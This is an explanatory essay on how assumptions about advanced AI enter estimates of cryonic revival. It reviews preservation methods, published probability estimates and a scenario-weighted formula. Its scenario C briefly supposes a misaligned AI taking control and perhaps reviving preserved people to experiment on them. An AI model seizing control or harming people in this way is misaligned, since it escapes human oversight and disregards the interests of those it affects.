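# How assumptions about advanced AI enter estimates of cryonic revival

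## Cryonics, revival and the AI outcomes that bear on it

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people's brains or bodies after legal death, usually at very low temperatures, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Researchers in the field often prefer the term biostasis, which also covers chemical methods that don't require very low temperatures. Few people have been preserved. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation, an Arizona organisation founded in 1972, had 252 people in long-term storage when *A Mathematical Model of Alcor’s Economic Survival* appeared. Fortune (2024) reported that Tomorrow Biostasis, a younger company, had preserved four people by the end of 2023 and had around 700 paying members.

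No one has revived a preserved person, and no one knows how to. A revival estimate, meaning a stated probability that a preserved person will one day return to conscious life, is therefore a forecast about technology that does not exist and about whether people will build it and choose to use it. A sufficiently capable AI might do the missing research, but it might also destroy the society that keeps the storage running. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) note both possibilities in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, a survey of 22 people who work in the field.

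### How preservation works

In their research roadmap *Biostasis*, McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024) write that they know of no jurisdiction where a team may start preservation before a health professional has pronounced legal death. By then the heart has stopped and the brain's cells have begun to break down, so speed matters a great deal. In a good case, a standby team already at the bedside cools the body with ice and water, restarts some circulation with chest compressions or a pump, and gives drugs against clots, which would keep the preserving solutions out of the brain.

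The next step is usually cryopreservation by vitrification. Ordinary freezing damages tissue because ice crystals tear and displace the cells. To avoid ice, the team replaces much of the tissue's water with cryoprotectants, solvents that work like antifreeze. When cooled, the mixture hardens into a glass that holds the molecules more or less where they were. But cryoprotectants are toxic at the concentrations needed. They also enter the brain through the blood–brain barrier (the lining that controls what passes from blood into brain tissue) more slowly than water leaves, so the brain shrinks.

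Storage is normally in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. The equipment is simple. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ewiges Leben zum Preis eines Hauses* (2026) describes steel cylinders in Arizona, almost three metres tall and with no electric cooling, which someone tops up with nitrogen once a week. This cold can crack the tissue, since different parts of the body contract at different rates. Storage at about −140 °C should reduce the cracking, but requires sensors, controllers and perhaps more frequent refills. The European Biostasis Foundation, a research foundation in Switzerland, received a whole-body unit of this kind in August 2026 and it was still in testing in September, according to *FutureNews* (2026), the news page of the advocacy group Cryonics Society.

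Alcor describes preservation as a "possibly centuries-long project" and keeps a separate trust to pay for the nitrogen and other upkeep. The trust held $17.3 million in 2022, or about $70,000 for each preserved person, and the income from that capital has to cover their upkeep for as long as they remain preserved.

Aldehyde fixation is the main alternative. Formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde links the tissue's proteins together, which locks its structure in place. The fixed brain can then be stored in preservative fluid at refrigerator temperature, or treated with cryoprotectants and cooled further. The company 21st Century Medicine used the combined method on rabbit and pig brains and won prizes for it in 2016 and 2018. The prizes required that people be able to trace nerve fibres continuously from their synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, in electron microscope images. Nobody has yet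 met that standard across a whole human brain. Fixation also alters the tissue's chemistry in a way that no present technology can reverse with enough precision, so a fixed brain will not start working again when it is warmed.

Preservation in real cases falls well short of laboratory results. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the motor nerves, who asked a German university hospital to preserve her brain after her assisted suicide. The autopsy took place 20 hours after death. The hospital fixed the brain for two weeks and examined a small sample. Synapses were still visible, but the mesh of fibres around the cells was full of small cavities. The hospital then put the brain in vitrification solution for storage at −150 °C. In two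 similar cases the delay was longer than a day, and the decay was visible to the naked eye.

According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, reversing the process "has never been done." Researchers have revived cryopreserved nematode worms, but no mammal. The closest result in brain tissue is reported in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026). The researchers vitrified slices of mouse hippocampus, a region central to memory, that were a third of a millimetre thick. They stored the slices for up to seven days and rewarmed them, and the cells fired again. Repeated stimulation strengthened one well-studied set of synapses to 138 per cent of the starting level, against 158 per cent in fresh slices, a difference that was not statistically significant in samples of seven and eight. Oxygen use was about a quarter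 below normal. It was reduced nearly as much in slices that had soaked in the cryoprotectant without deep cooling, which suggests that the chemicals rather than the cold caused that damage.

The result is impressive, but it applies only to very thin slices. They cooled at an estimated 130 degrees a second, which is too fast for a whole brain, and in a large organ the cryoprotectants keep doing harm throughout the slower cooling. As *Structural brain preservation* acknowledges, cryobiologists remain sceptical of suspended animation for people because nobody can yet reversibly preserve a human-sized heart or brain, let alone a body.

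### Information-theoretic death

Cryonicists answer that present-day reversibility is the wrong test. In *Information-Theoretic Death*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle counts a person as dead only when damage has so disrupted the structures that encode memory and personality that nobody could recover them even in principle. Merkle compares this with a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working at once, but the pattern on its disk is still there, and with enough effort someone could repair the machine with its contents intact. If someone burned the disk and stirred the ashes, no repair would be possible, and cremation does the same to a brain.

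There is decent evidence that a brain can stop without losing its contents. Cryonics Archive's *2.05 Various meanings of death* points out that surgeons sometimes cool patients to 18 °C, or in one case 9 °C, until the brain's electrical activity stops, and that these patients can recover with no neurological harm. This evidence doesn't settle whether the contents would also survive hours without blood flow, then cryoprotectants, then decades of storage. The comparison with a disk is less help here, because engineers know exactly how a disk stores data, but there is only a majority view on how brains store memories. In the 2025 survey, 17 of 21 practitioners agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in the connections between neurons and their strengths. Nobody knows how much of this structure a person can lose and still be the same person, and one respondent objected that "death is not all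 or nothing".

The most relevant human evidence is a recent study summarised in *Reading the Unreadable* (Radomski, 2026), an essay in favour of cryonics. Greg Fahy and colleagues vitrified the brain of a 73-year-old man about seven hours after legal death. Biopsies showed shrunken but largely intact cells and synapses, with no ice damage at the magnifications they used. *Honey I Shrunk the Brain*, a sympathetic post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the team examined the rehydrated human tissue only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether the connections are traceable. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), 334 US physicians gave a median probability of 25.5 per cent that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information.

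Merkle's criterion is useful for any argument about AI because it does not depend on who does the repair. A more capable AI could infer more from a damaged brain than a less capable one, but no AI can recover information that is gone.

### Three proposed routes to revival

Cell repair would mend the body in place. In the version Robert Freitas published in 2022, sensors inside the blood vessels would map the tissue down to details of about 100 nanometres, and tiny robots would then replace the damaged molecules. The map would not be detailed enough if memory depends on anything smaller.

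Molecular nanotechnology refers to proposed machines that could repair or rebuild tissue molecule by molecule. Merkle (1994) wrote that "the atoms in a frozen brain are in the wrong places" and must be put back. The machines would take the brain apart layer by layer, record where everything was, and reassemble it in working order, undoing any chemical cross-links in the process.

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer, with a simulated or robotic body. People disagree about whether the result would be the original person or a very good copy. Of the 22 practitioners, 16 at least leaned towards calling it genuine revival and five leaned against.

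None of these technologies exists. The practitioners mostly expected emulation to come first and thought cell repair was the least likely to work on anyone preserved up to 2025.

### Four outcomes of the AI transition

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, including science. An aligned AI pursues what the people it affects would want from it, and a misaligned AI does not. A misaligned superintelligence could be as good at repairing brains as an aligned one, because alignment concerns an AI's aims rather than its ability. The AI transition is the period in which superintelligence arrives and the world then settles into a lasting form. Preserved people cannot argue, vote, bargain or run away during that period, as living people can, so what happens to them depends on what happens to the vault where they are stored.

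Four scenarios cover most of the ground.

- Scenario A is aligned superintelligence: people or machines keep the vault cold, and those inside wait for someone to choose to revive them.
- Scenario B is human extinction with the preserved destroyed: nobody refills the nitrogen, or something demolishes the site, and the contents of the vault are lost.
- Scenario C is misaligned AI in control, with some people or remains kept: the vault lasts only if the AI maintains it or lets someone else do so.
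- Scenario D is no superintelligence for a century or more: staff must go on filling the vessels for generations, through whatever bankruptcies, lawsuits and wars come along.

An AI that faithfully serves a small ruling group, against the wishes of everyone else it affects, is misaligned on this definition, so it belongs under C if it leaves anyone or anything in place. C also covers the case where humanity dies out but an AI keeps the preserved brains. A vault can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, too. Merkle's *Will Cryonics Work?* lists the failure of the cryonics organisation, the collapse of civilisation and a legal ban among the causes of premature thawing. These risks matter most in scenario D because the wait is longest.

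Writers on cryonics do not always consider all four. Merkle sets aside "dystopian futures" in his optimistic estimate. One practitioner in the 2025 survey expected "AI dominance, a scenario which I do not expect to include revival", which treats C as equivalent to B for preserved people. This assumption about what a misaligned AI would do with stored human brains may be right, but it needs an argument.

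### Probability and value

To estimate the probability of revival, someone has to judge how likely each scenario is and how likely revival is within it, then multiply the two and add up the results across scenarios. The estimate doesn't measure how good or bad the revived life would be, because every return to conscious life counts as a success, whoever brings it about and for whatever purpose.

Cryonicists have often treated the second question as settled. In Merkle's table of outcomes, people who choose preservation live if it works and die if it does not, while people who decline die either way. The table leaves out the possibility of waking to a life worse than death, so on its terms preservation can hardly be a mistake. Robert Ettinger made a similar argument in 1964, that the dead have nothing to lose.

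Scenario C shows why that entry matters. If a misaligned AI revived everyone in a vault to experiment on them, a high revival estimate would have been correct, but those people would have been better off cremated. The risk also depends on the route to revival. Emulation may be the most likely to arrive first, but an emulated person lives on a computer that somebody else may control. McKenzie and colleagues observe that this danger may matter most to people who believe the emulation would really be them.

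## How published estimates account for the future

Published estimates of the chance of revival range from well under 1 per cent to 85 per cent or more. Estimators disagree about how well present methods preserve a brain, but much of the gap comes from how they account for the decades or centuries afterwards. Some multiply in a probability that civilisation survives, while others assume a tolerable future. A 2025 survey asked about extinction separately. Hardly any of these estimates mention AI, so readers have to look for its influence in the assumptions about extinction, new technology and the goodwill of whoever is around later.

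### Harris and the Warren equation

Later writers keep returning to *Will Cryonics Work? Examining the Probabilities*, which the physician Steven Harris (1989) wrote for Alcor's newsletter. Harris used an equation from Dale Warren, a chemical engineer, that multiplies thirteen probabilities, one for each thing that has to go right. It resembles the Drake equation in astronomy, which multiplies several factors to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy humans might detect. Harris gave each probability an optimistic and a pessimistic value. Success means that, at some future date, an ageless being has at least half of the preserved person's memories and feels like the same person.

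Eight of the terms cover whether personality lies in the physical structure of the brain, whether the brain reaches the cryonicists in time, and whether storage survives accidents, bad management, social upheaval and prohibition. Together they come to 0.40 with the optimistic values and 0.03 with the pessimistic ones. The last five terms cover the steps from storage to revival.

| Term | What has to be true | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
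|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | Full-scale nanotechnology is physically possible | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Pj | Mankind develops it | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Pk | Mankind, society and the cryonics organisation survive its development | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pl | Revival becomes cheap enough for someone to pay for it | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Pm | Society permits revival | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Harris was nearly certain that nanotechnology is possible, since living cells are already machines that copy themselves, and nearly certain that people would build it. Harris also didn't see the cost of revival as a serious obstacle. Once machines can copy themselves, routine work costs almost nothing and information about the past becomes one of the few scarce goods, so somebody should want the memories in a twentieth-century brain. Harris was less confident that revival would be allowed. A society of people who never age might have to restrict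 births, and for the same reason might not welcome preserved people.

Survival gets the lowest of the thirteen optimistic values. Machines able to repair a brain could also be used as weapons, or escape control and consume the biosphere, and Harris thought that most of the safeguards under discussion dealt only with accidents. Space colonies might save the species but wouldn't help anyone stored in a vault on Earth.

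The thirteen terms multiply to 15 per cent with Harris's optimistic values and 0.23 per cent with his pessimistic ones. If the chance of surviving nanotechnology were 100 per cent and the other terms stayed the same, the results would be 30 per cent and 1.1 per cent. His guess about that one term therefore lowers the optimistic estimate by a factor of two and the pessimistic estimate by a factor of five.

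Someone writing the list today would probably put superintelligence in that slot. It fits quite well, because the technology that makes revival possible may also end the storage. But one of Harris's reasons for the low value applies poorly to AI. Harris noted that astronomers see no stars enclosed by an advanced civilisation to collect their energy, and inferred that nanotechnology is either impossible or horribly dangerous. A misaligned AI that had replaced its makers could also spread and enclose stars, so the absence of enclosed stars is poor evidence that AI destroys the civilisations that build it. Pk also has only two outcomes: either mankind, society and the cryonics organisation all survive, or the preserved are lost. It therefore omits scenario C, where an AI takes control and keeps some of the brains.

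Mike Perry, a computer scientist, answered Harris in an appendix to the article. Seven of the thirteen terms concern society, and Harris had multiplied them as if each were a separate toss of a coin, which brought the social part down to between 0.008 and 0.18. Perry thought most of them would rise or fall together. If cryonics became popular, a ban would be unlikely, money for revival would be easier to find, and the organisations would face more scrutiny. Perry's appendix therefore replaced all seven with a formula that branches on one event, the reversible vitrification of a brain within twenty years:

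Pn = Ps × (Pv × Py + (1 − Pv) × Pz)

Here Ps is the chance that the person stays in storage for those twenty years (0.75 to 0.95), and Pv is the chance that reversible vitrification arrives in that time (0.60 to 0.90). Py is the chance that society then treats preserved people well (0.85 to 0.95), and Pz is the same chance if vitrification doesn't arrive (0.01 to 0.50). These values give 0.39 to 0.86 for the social part. With Perry's technical values, which are close to Harris's, the whole estimate becomes 13 to 77 per cent.

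The twenty years ended in 2009, and nobody has yet vitrified and revived a whole mammalian brain, so only the more pessimistic branch of Perry's forecast still applies. For someone in storage since 1989, Perry's figures now put the chance of revival between 0.3 and 45 per cent. The forecast has held up poorly, but the branching was an improvement because it let one event change several terms at once.

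### Longer lists, still without AI

In *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011), Jeff Kaufman considered whether cryonics was worth about $300 a year and listed 31 ways it could fail. Kaufman estimated a 0.30 probability that everyone would die while the brain was in storage, 0.50 that nobody would ever develop the technology to extract its information, and 0.30 that nobody would be interested in that information. The resulting odds of success were 1 in 567. Kaufman would have signed up at 1 in 33.

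On these numbers, a person has about a 1 in 7 chance of being preserved properly. The later steps reduce the chance of revival by a further factor of almost 80.

Kaufman dealt with Perry's complaint in a footnote. Each probability assumes that none of the failures higher up the list has happened, so the estimate for all cryonics companies going bankrupt covers only bankruptcies in a society that hasn't collapsed. This makes it valid to multiply the probabilities, but it also makes them hard to estimate. To estimate the twenty-first, a person has to imagine a world in which the first twenty failures haven't happened.

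Kaufman's list has no entry for AI, and its examples of what might cause extinction are nuclear war, a comet strike and nanotechnology. But AI would affect several entries, raising some risks and lowering others. Suppose a reader who expects superintelligence sets four of the risks to zero: that nobody develops the means to extract the information, that nobody develops the means to run people in simulation, and that either step costs too much. The odds improve from 1 in 567 to about 1 in 129. If the same reader also raises the risk of extinction from 0.30 to 0.65, the odds fall to about 1 in 259. Readers can't tell from Kaufman's total which of these beliefs it reflects, and neither change brings the odds close to 1 in 33.

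Kaufman later collected other people's estimates in a spreadsheet, *Cryonics Probabilties* [sic]. They include one from 2009 by the economist Robin Hanson and two by LessWrong members, one of whom has since deleted their account. The table compares their terms for whether civilisation survives and whether anyone would be willing to carry out the revival. The comparison is rough because each person worded the terms differently.

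| Estimate | Civilisation survives | Someone is willing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, optimistic | 0.50 | 0.80 | 15% |
| Harris, pessimistic | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23% |
| Hanson, 2009 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6.7% |
| jimrandomh, LessWrong | 0.75 | 0.80 | 29% |
| Deleted account, LessWrong | 0.50 | 0.95 | 23% |
| Kaufman, 2011 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.18% |

Kaufman is about as hopeful about civilisation as the person with the deleted account, but gives odds more than a hundred times lower. Part of the gap comes from the length of Kaufman's list and part from pessimism about preservation. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) reports the answers when Kaufman put nearly the same questions to a group on a bus back from New York. Six people, including Kaufman, gave odds from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,500. Kaufman differed most from the others on whether current methods preserve enough of the brain, a disagreement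 that no assumption about AI would settle. One person put the chance that they fail at zero, while Kaufman put it at 95 per cent after reading a neuroscientist's comments online.

### Estimates that assume a good future

Merkle puts the chance of revival at 85 per cent or more after "discounting dystopian futures". The estimate also assumes that the preservation is reasonably good, that molecular nanotechnology develops more or less as expected, and that someone applies it to the preserved. Under those conditions, Merkle sees few remaining risks. He expects background radiation to take about 6,000 years to do serious harm, and thinks Alcor is unlikely to fail unless there is a catastrophe. The main remaining risk is that dementia has destroyed a person's memories before death, which Merkle puts very roughly at 10 per cent.

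The 85 per cent estimate is a reasonable answer to a narrow question, one that excludes some possible futures. Merkle says he left these futures out because it is difficult to assign probabilities to them. But omitting them has the same effect on the final number as setting their probability to zero, and a person deciding whether to sign up could still face any of them.

Merkle's estimate of 85 per cent assumes that a dystopian future is avoided. If preserved people have no chance in such a future, the estimate without that assumption is 0.85 times the probability of avoiding it. Harris's two values for surviving nanotechnology give 43 per cent and 17 per cent. Merkle's estimate also assumes adequate preservation, and this assumption matters just as much. Multiplying by the US physicians' median of 25.5 per cent for adequate preservation lowers the more optimistic result from 43 to 11 per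 cent. This is fairly safe, since how well a brain is preserved has little to do with whether civilisation survives.

Surveys can include the same kind of condition, and it is easy to miss. LessWrong's yearly survey asked its members how likely an average person frozen today was to return to life, "conditional on no global catastrophe destroying civilization before then". The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* reports that the most common answer in 2014 was 10 per cent. The median answer was 7 per cent among members older than 26, the median age, and 12 per cent among younger members. Someone who expected AI to destroy civilisation could consistently have answered 90 per cent. Quoting the 10 per cent as an unconditional chance of revival therefore misstates what members were asked.

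Forecasting sites usually leave out such conditions. In response to a 2018 question on Metaculus, users give a median probability of 2 per cent that anyone who has spent a year or more in storage will be revived by the end of 2049. A similar question, *Will a cryonically frozen individual be resuscitated before 2100?*, posted by the user ForkLeaf (2023), stands at 6 per cent. The figure for a revival or emulation before 2200 is 50 per cent.

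These forecasts should account for every future, including those that AI brings about, but they concern whether *any* preserved person is revived, so one success among hundreds would be enough. On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate that 1.42% of the people preserved between 2020 and 2050 will be revived by 2200. This figure isn't quite one person's chance of revival either, because if there were an even chance that nobody is revived, the median percentage would be near zero however many people were revived otherwise.

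The closest thing to a personal estimate is a forecasting question about whether someone who died and was frozen today would "wake up". *What is the probability of cryonics working?*, by Max More, a philosopher who once ran Alcor, reports that 436 forecasters put the probability at 5.8 per cent. The forecast had been around 30 per cent in 2021 and fell a long way in six months, for no reason More could identify. Forecasters also have little to gain from accounting for the risk of extinction on a question like this, since nobody would be left to score their forecasts if it happened.

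### The 2025 survey of practitioners

McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners how likely each possible problem was to cause information-theoretic death on its own, if everything else worked out. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. Most came through the researchers' own networks or had spoken at a biostasis conference. The researchers asked them to imagine that they, or someone they knew who had signed up, would legally die within the next month.

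On average, respondents put the chance that all humans die during storage at 32 per cent, that the storage organisation fails at 33 per cent, and that technological civilisation collapses at 22 per cent. They put the chance that nobody ever develops a revival method, even though one is possible, at 26 per cent. The largest figure, 38 per cent, was for preservation being inadequate even when the team does everything right. Most of the remaining problems were delays or mistakes around the time of death.

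Respondents to the survey put the chance of human extinction before revival, from any cause, at 32 per cent. Several mentioned AI in their comments, but the survey didn't ask how much of that figure came from it. The respondents are specialists in neuroscience, cryobiology and clinical care, so their opinions on human extinction deserve no special weight. The survey also treats the death of all humans as the end of any chance of revival, which again rules out an AI that keeps the brains after humanity has gone.

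McKenzie and colleagues warn readers not to multiply the probabilities. They had told respondents that these could add up to more than 100 per cent and were not independent. Nearly all of them depend on how hard revival is. If it is hard, it needs better preservation and takes longer to develop, which leaves more time for an organisation to fail or a war to break out. Multiplying the chances of escaping all eleven problems would give 1.9 per cent, a number that no respondent gave and that doesn't follow from their answers.

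### More's objection

More, who is also one of the survey's authors, sees a deeper problem. In More's view, multiplying probabilities is useful only if they are objective and independent, as they are for an engineer who has watched thousands of identical parts fail. More accepts only one of Harris's thirteen terms as even arguably objective, the chance that cryonicists get control of the brain in time. That term has past cases to count, while most of the others concern events that will happen once or not at all. Many also depend on what people do. For example, an organisation can move its vault to another country if a ban is coming, and members can move closer to the vault.

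The length of the list is also a problem, because anyone can split a term into smaller ones, and each added term below 100 per cent lowers the result. This method could make almost any ordinary event look unlikely. Thirteen terms at 90 per cent each multiply to 25 per cent, and at 70 per cent each they multiply to about 1 per cent (More says 0.1, which looks like a slip).

Splitting the chance of revival into steps can lower people's estimates, even though it shouldn't change the total. In *Cryonics Chances* (2024), Hanson reports online polls that divided revival into eight steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had gone right, and then asked for the total directly. The product of the typical answers was about 60 times smaller than the typical total. If people answered consistently, the two would match. For example, a 0.80 chance that someone will pay for revival could be split into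 a 0.90 chance that the law allows revival and a 0.89 chance that someone pays given that the law allows it, which multiply to about 0.80.

The median respondent saw a 72 per cent chance that no sufficiently advanced civilisation would ever arise near Earth, and an 81 per cent chance that such a civilisation would choose not to revive frozen people. Hanson put these chances at 20 and 10 per cent. He was far more worried about the organisations, giving them only a 15 per cent chance of keeping people frozen for long enough, and his overall estimate for revival was 4 per cent.

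Guessing the total probability directly is also unreliable. In research that More cites, people tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of necessary events when they judge it as a whole. This was one of the original reasons for listing the events separately.

The inputs aren't objective, as More says, and no formula can make them so. But any other way of deciding whether to sign up, including gut feeling, also relies on subjective judgments. A formula can at least keep a person's guesses consistent with one another. The dependence between terms is a more practical problem, which Perry had already mostly solved in 1989.

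### Weighting by scenario

The remedy is to estimate the terms separately for each kind of future, and only then combine them:

P = q × the sum over scenarios of [P(scenario) × k × c × w]

P is the revival estimate, and q is the probability that the preserved brain still holds enough information when it enters storage. The term q stands outside the sum because the AI transition can't change what a preservation team has already done. The other three terms vary by scenario. Of these, k is the probability that the person is still in storage when revival would have to take place, c is the probability that the capability to revive them exists, and w is the probability that someone who has the capability chooses to use it. As in Kaufman's list, each term assumes that the earlier conditions have been met.

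The values below are invented to show how the formula behaves and are not a forecast. The example uses 0.5 for q. The practitioners' average answer implies 0.62 under ideal conditions, and the physicians' median was less than half that. In a survey that the Cryonics Society mentions, neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40 per cent that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain. All three figures assume good preservation, so 0.5 is high for someone who dies alone and far from help.

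| Scenario | P(scenario) | k | c | w | Added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: aligned superintelligence | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 11.34% |
| B: extinction, preserved destroyed | 0.20 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| C: misaligned AI in control, some people or remains kept | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34% |
| D: no superintelligence for a century or more | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.90% |

The total probability of revival is 12.6 per cent, and nine tenths of it comes from scenario A. The ability to revive people is as likely to exist in B and C as in A, but in B no preserved patients remain, and in C the AI seldom chooses to revive them. In D people are fairly willing to revive patients, but the vault has to last for generations and the technology may never be developed.

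The terms need to be multiplied within each scenario because the arrival of aligned superintelligence raises all three together. Averaged across the four scenarios, weighted by probability, k is 0.535, c is 0.75 and w is 0.445. Multiplying these averages together and by q gives 8.9 per cent, which is almost a third too low, although the inputs are the same. Suppose someone learns only that the vault is still cold when the time for revival comes. That rules out B and raises the probability of A from 40 to 67 per cent, so capability and willingness are both more likely than their averages suggest.

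Four scenarios are still a coarse division. Within D, for example, a war in the sixtieth year could both empty the vault and set back the research, so a careful forecaster might split D in two. Splitting it doesn't lower the estimate in the way that More objects to, because the probabilities of the new scenarios must still add up to D's original 25 per cent.

The formula also shows how much the choice of method can change an estimate when the beliefs behind it stay the same. Someone who held the beliefs in the table but set aside the bad futures, as Merkle does, and counted only scenario A would report 28 per cent. Someone with the same beliefs who multiplied the averages, as Harris does, would report 8.9 per cent.

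## Why proponents rely on superintelligent science

Nine tenths of the 12.6 per cent in the illustration comes from scenario A, where an aligned superintelligence has a 0.9 chance of being able to revive someone whose brain still holds enough information. Nobody can yet revive even a preserved mouse, so the 0.9 needs justification. The usual justification is that a superintelligence would do the science that people haven't managed to do. Cryonicists originally trusted medicine to keep improving, and came to AI through nanotechnology.

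### From better medicine to AI researchers

Robert Ettinger, who taught physics at a college in Michigan, launched the cryonics movement with *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962). The book opens with the fact that extreme cold can preserve the dead indefinitely. It then assumes that if civilisation endures, "medical science should eventually be able to repair almost any damage", including damage from freezing (quoted by bheater in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*). Ettinger imagined machines that might restore frozen tissue one molecule at a time, but his argument didn't depend on any particular invention or set a date.

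Eric Drexler, an engineer at MIT, supplied a mechanism in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985), a talk to a life-extension festival. It describes molecular machines that could enter a cell, find a chemical link that shouldn't be there and cut it. Drexler also saw nanotechnology as an indirect way to promote cryonics. He thought people tend to resist the idea that they might escape death, but could become interested in nanotechnology for its own sake and then find that it made cryonics look reasonable.

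A year later, Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) assigned the research itself to AI. Drexler argued that even if human engineers with molecular tools would need a million years to develop cell repair machines, AI systems working a million times faster would finish "in a single calendar year". He based that speed on a comparison of hardware. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, and electronic switches respond a hundred million times faster than synapses. Drexler expected many fields of technology to advance quickly to the "limits set by natural law" and then stop.

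Other advocates soon took up this idea. In *Cell Repair Technology*, Wowk (1988) wrote in Alcor's magazine that mature nanotechnology implied a medicine that could reverse severe freezing injury, and even the destruction of every tissue except the brain.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) lists "reanimation of cryonics patients" among the things a superintelligence would probably develop, along with mind uploading and an end to ageing. He presents them as applications of molecular manufacturing and cites Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. The list therefore adds a more capable inventor to Drexler's case but no new evidence about brains.

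Bostrom's better-known remark comes from a 2018 answer to Gizmodo, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why things aren’t looking good for cryogenically frozen people*. He thought that preservation and storage were already possible, but that bringing anyone back "may however require the assistance of machine superintelligence". This differs from his 2003 claim that superintelligence would probably be enough for revival. Only the 2003 claim supports a high value for capability in scenario A. If superintelligence were strictly necessary, capability in scenario D would be zero, and the total would fall from 12.6 to 11.7 per cent.

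Some advocates now challenge AI optimists with this argument. They say that anyone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing and disease should hardly think a well-preserved brain is beyond saving. That is a fair reply to someone who expects those cures but scoffs at revival. But much depends on how well the brain is preserved, and revival might have to read or rebuild a person's memories, which a treatment for ageing never has to do because the living patient still has them.

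The whole argument runs as follows:

1. Physics permits the repair of a preserved brain.
2. A superintelligence can eventually do whatever physics permits.
3. So the only technical obstacle to revival is information that has already gone.

### Whether physics permits the repair

Merkle described the problem as atoms in the wrong places and calculated how much memory it would take to record the position of every atom in the brain. At 100 bits per atom and ten atoms of storage per bit, the record would fill a little over a cubic metre. That is an enormous amount of data by present standards, but building such a memory would not violate any law of physics or chemistry.

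Drexler argued that living things already perform each operation a repair machine would need. White blood cells move through tissue, antibodies recognise molecules by touch, digestive enzymes take damaged molecules apart, and dividing cells build every part they contain. He reasoned that extensive repairs shouldn't take vastly more work than building a new cell, which takes a mammal's body a few hours, so he allowed days or weeks for a patient.

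In Drexler's sketch of a revival, repair starts while the patient is still in liquid nitrogen. Tiny machines clear the glassy protectant from the blood vessels and then the cells, leaving a temporary scaffold to hold everything in place as the body warms. Other machines send the structure and position of each molecule to a computer inside the cell, which works out where the molecule belongs. Once everything is back in place, the machines let the cells' chemistry restart gradually until the heart beats.

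The biochemist Gene Brown, also at MIT, let Drexler quote him as saying that, given enough time and effort, artificial molecular machines might separate cross-linked proteins and repair them. The conversation behind the quote hadn't touched on medicine, so Brown was endorsing a claim about chemistry, not cryonics.

This is the strongest part of the argument, and nobody seems to have named a physical law that the repair would break. But living cells perform these operations separately, while the repair needs a machine that performs them all, in the right order, throughout a damaged brain. A dividing cell also works from an intact set of genetic instructions. The computer in Drexler's sketch has to infer the brain's state before the damage, and no existing molecular machine does anything like that.

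### Experiments and manufacturing

AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics during 2026, which makes superhuman research much easier to believe in than it was in 1986. But a computer can check a proof line by line without any laboratory work, whereas checking a method of brain repair requires trying it on actual brains.

Drexler conceded that experiments would slow AI down, "but not so much as one might expect". He argued that assemblers, his name for machines that build things molecule by molecule, would make every part to an exact specification, so designers could calculate what they now have to test. Assemblers would also build apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once. But people or AI would first have to make assemblers using ordinary chemistry, and AI's thinking speed is little help in estimating how long that would take.

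The record since 1985 offers some support for each side. In his talk, Drexler named protein design as a way to build the first molecular machines. Genetic engineers could already make any protein they liked, but they couldn't tell which one would fold into the shape they wanted. AI has since removed much of that obstacle. A protein structure that might once have taken a doctoral student years to determine now takes about a minute of computing. General-purpose assemblers haven't followed, so ignorance of how proteins fold can't have been the only obstacle.

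Testing memory adds a further delay. To find out whether memories survive preservation, researchers have to teach an animal something, preserve it, revive it and test it. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) describes the one encouraging case, in which nematode worms kept a learned behaviour after vitrification and revival. One of the paper's authors ran that study, and no one has independently replicated it. The worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a person. A superintelligence could run thousands of such trials on mice in parallel, but the mice would still take just as long to mature. Simulated brains might replace some trials once there was enough laboratory data to make the simulations trustworthy.

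Manufacturing is more of a problem for some routes than for others. Drexler's procedure puts trillions of devices into a single patient, and it is hard to imagine making that many without machines that copy themselves. Emulation requires less manufacturing. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2010 proposal by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth to embed a chemically fixed brain, slice it, scan the slices with electron microscopes and build the emulation from the images. Laboratories can already do every step except building the emulation on small pieces of tissue. Critics object that such a scan would contain no molecular information, although other kinds of microscopy can already locate some molecules and may improve.

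For someone in storage, slow progress is much better than none. Merkle thought the date of the breakthrough was unimportant because any time in the next few centuries would be soon enough. If a superintelligence needed thirty years of laboratory work, the person would have to be kept cold for thirty more years. The delay would lower the probability that the person is still in storage, which is one reason the arrival date of superintelligence matters, but it would leave the estimate of what the technology can eventually do roughly unchanged. The claim that superintelligence can do whatever physics permits is therefore easier to defend without Drexler's single year, though it remains an extrapolation from a kind of AI that nobody has built.

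### Information that is gone

Drexler accepted the limit that Merkle's criterion sets. McKenzie and colleagues compare a brain past that limit with Linear A, an ancient script that no one can read because too little of it survives.

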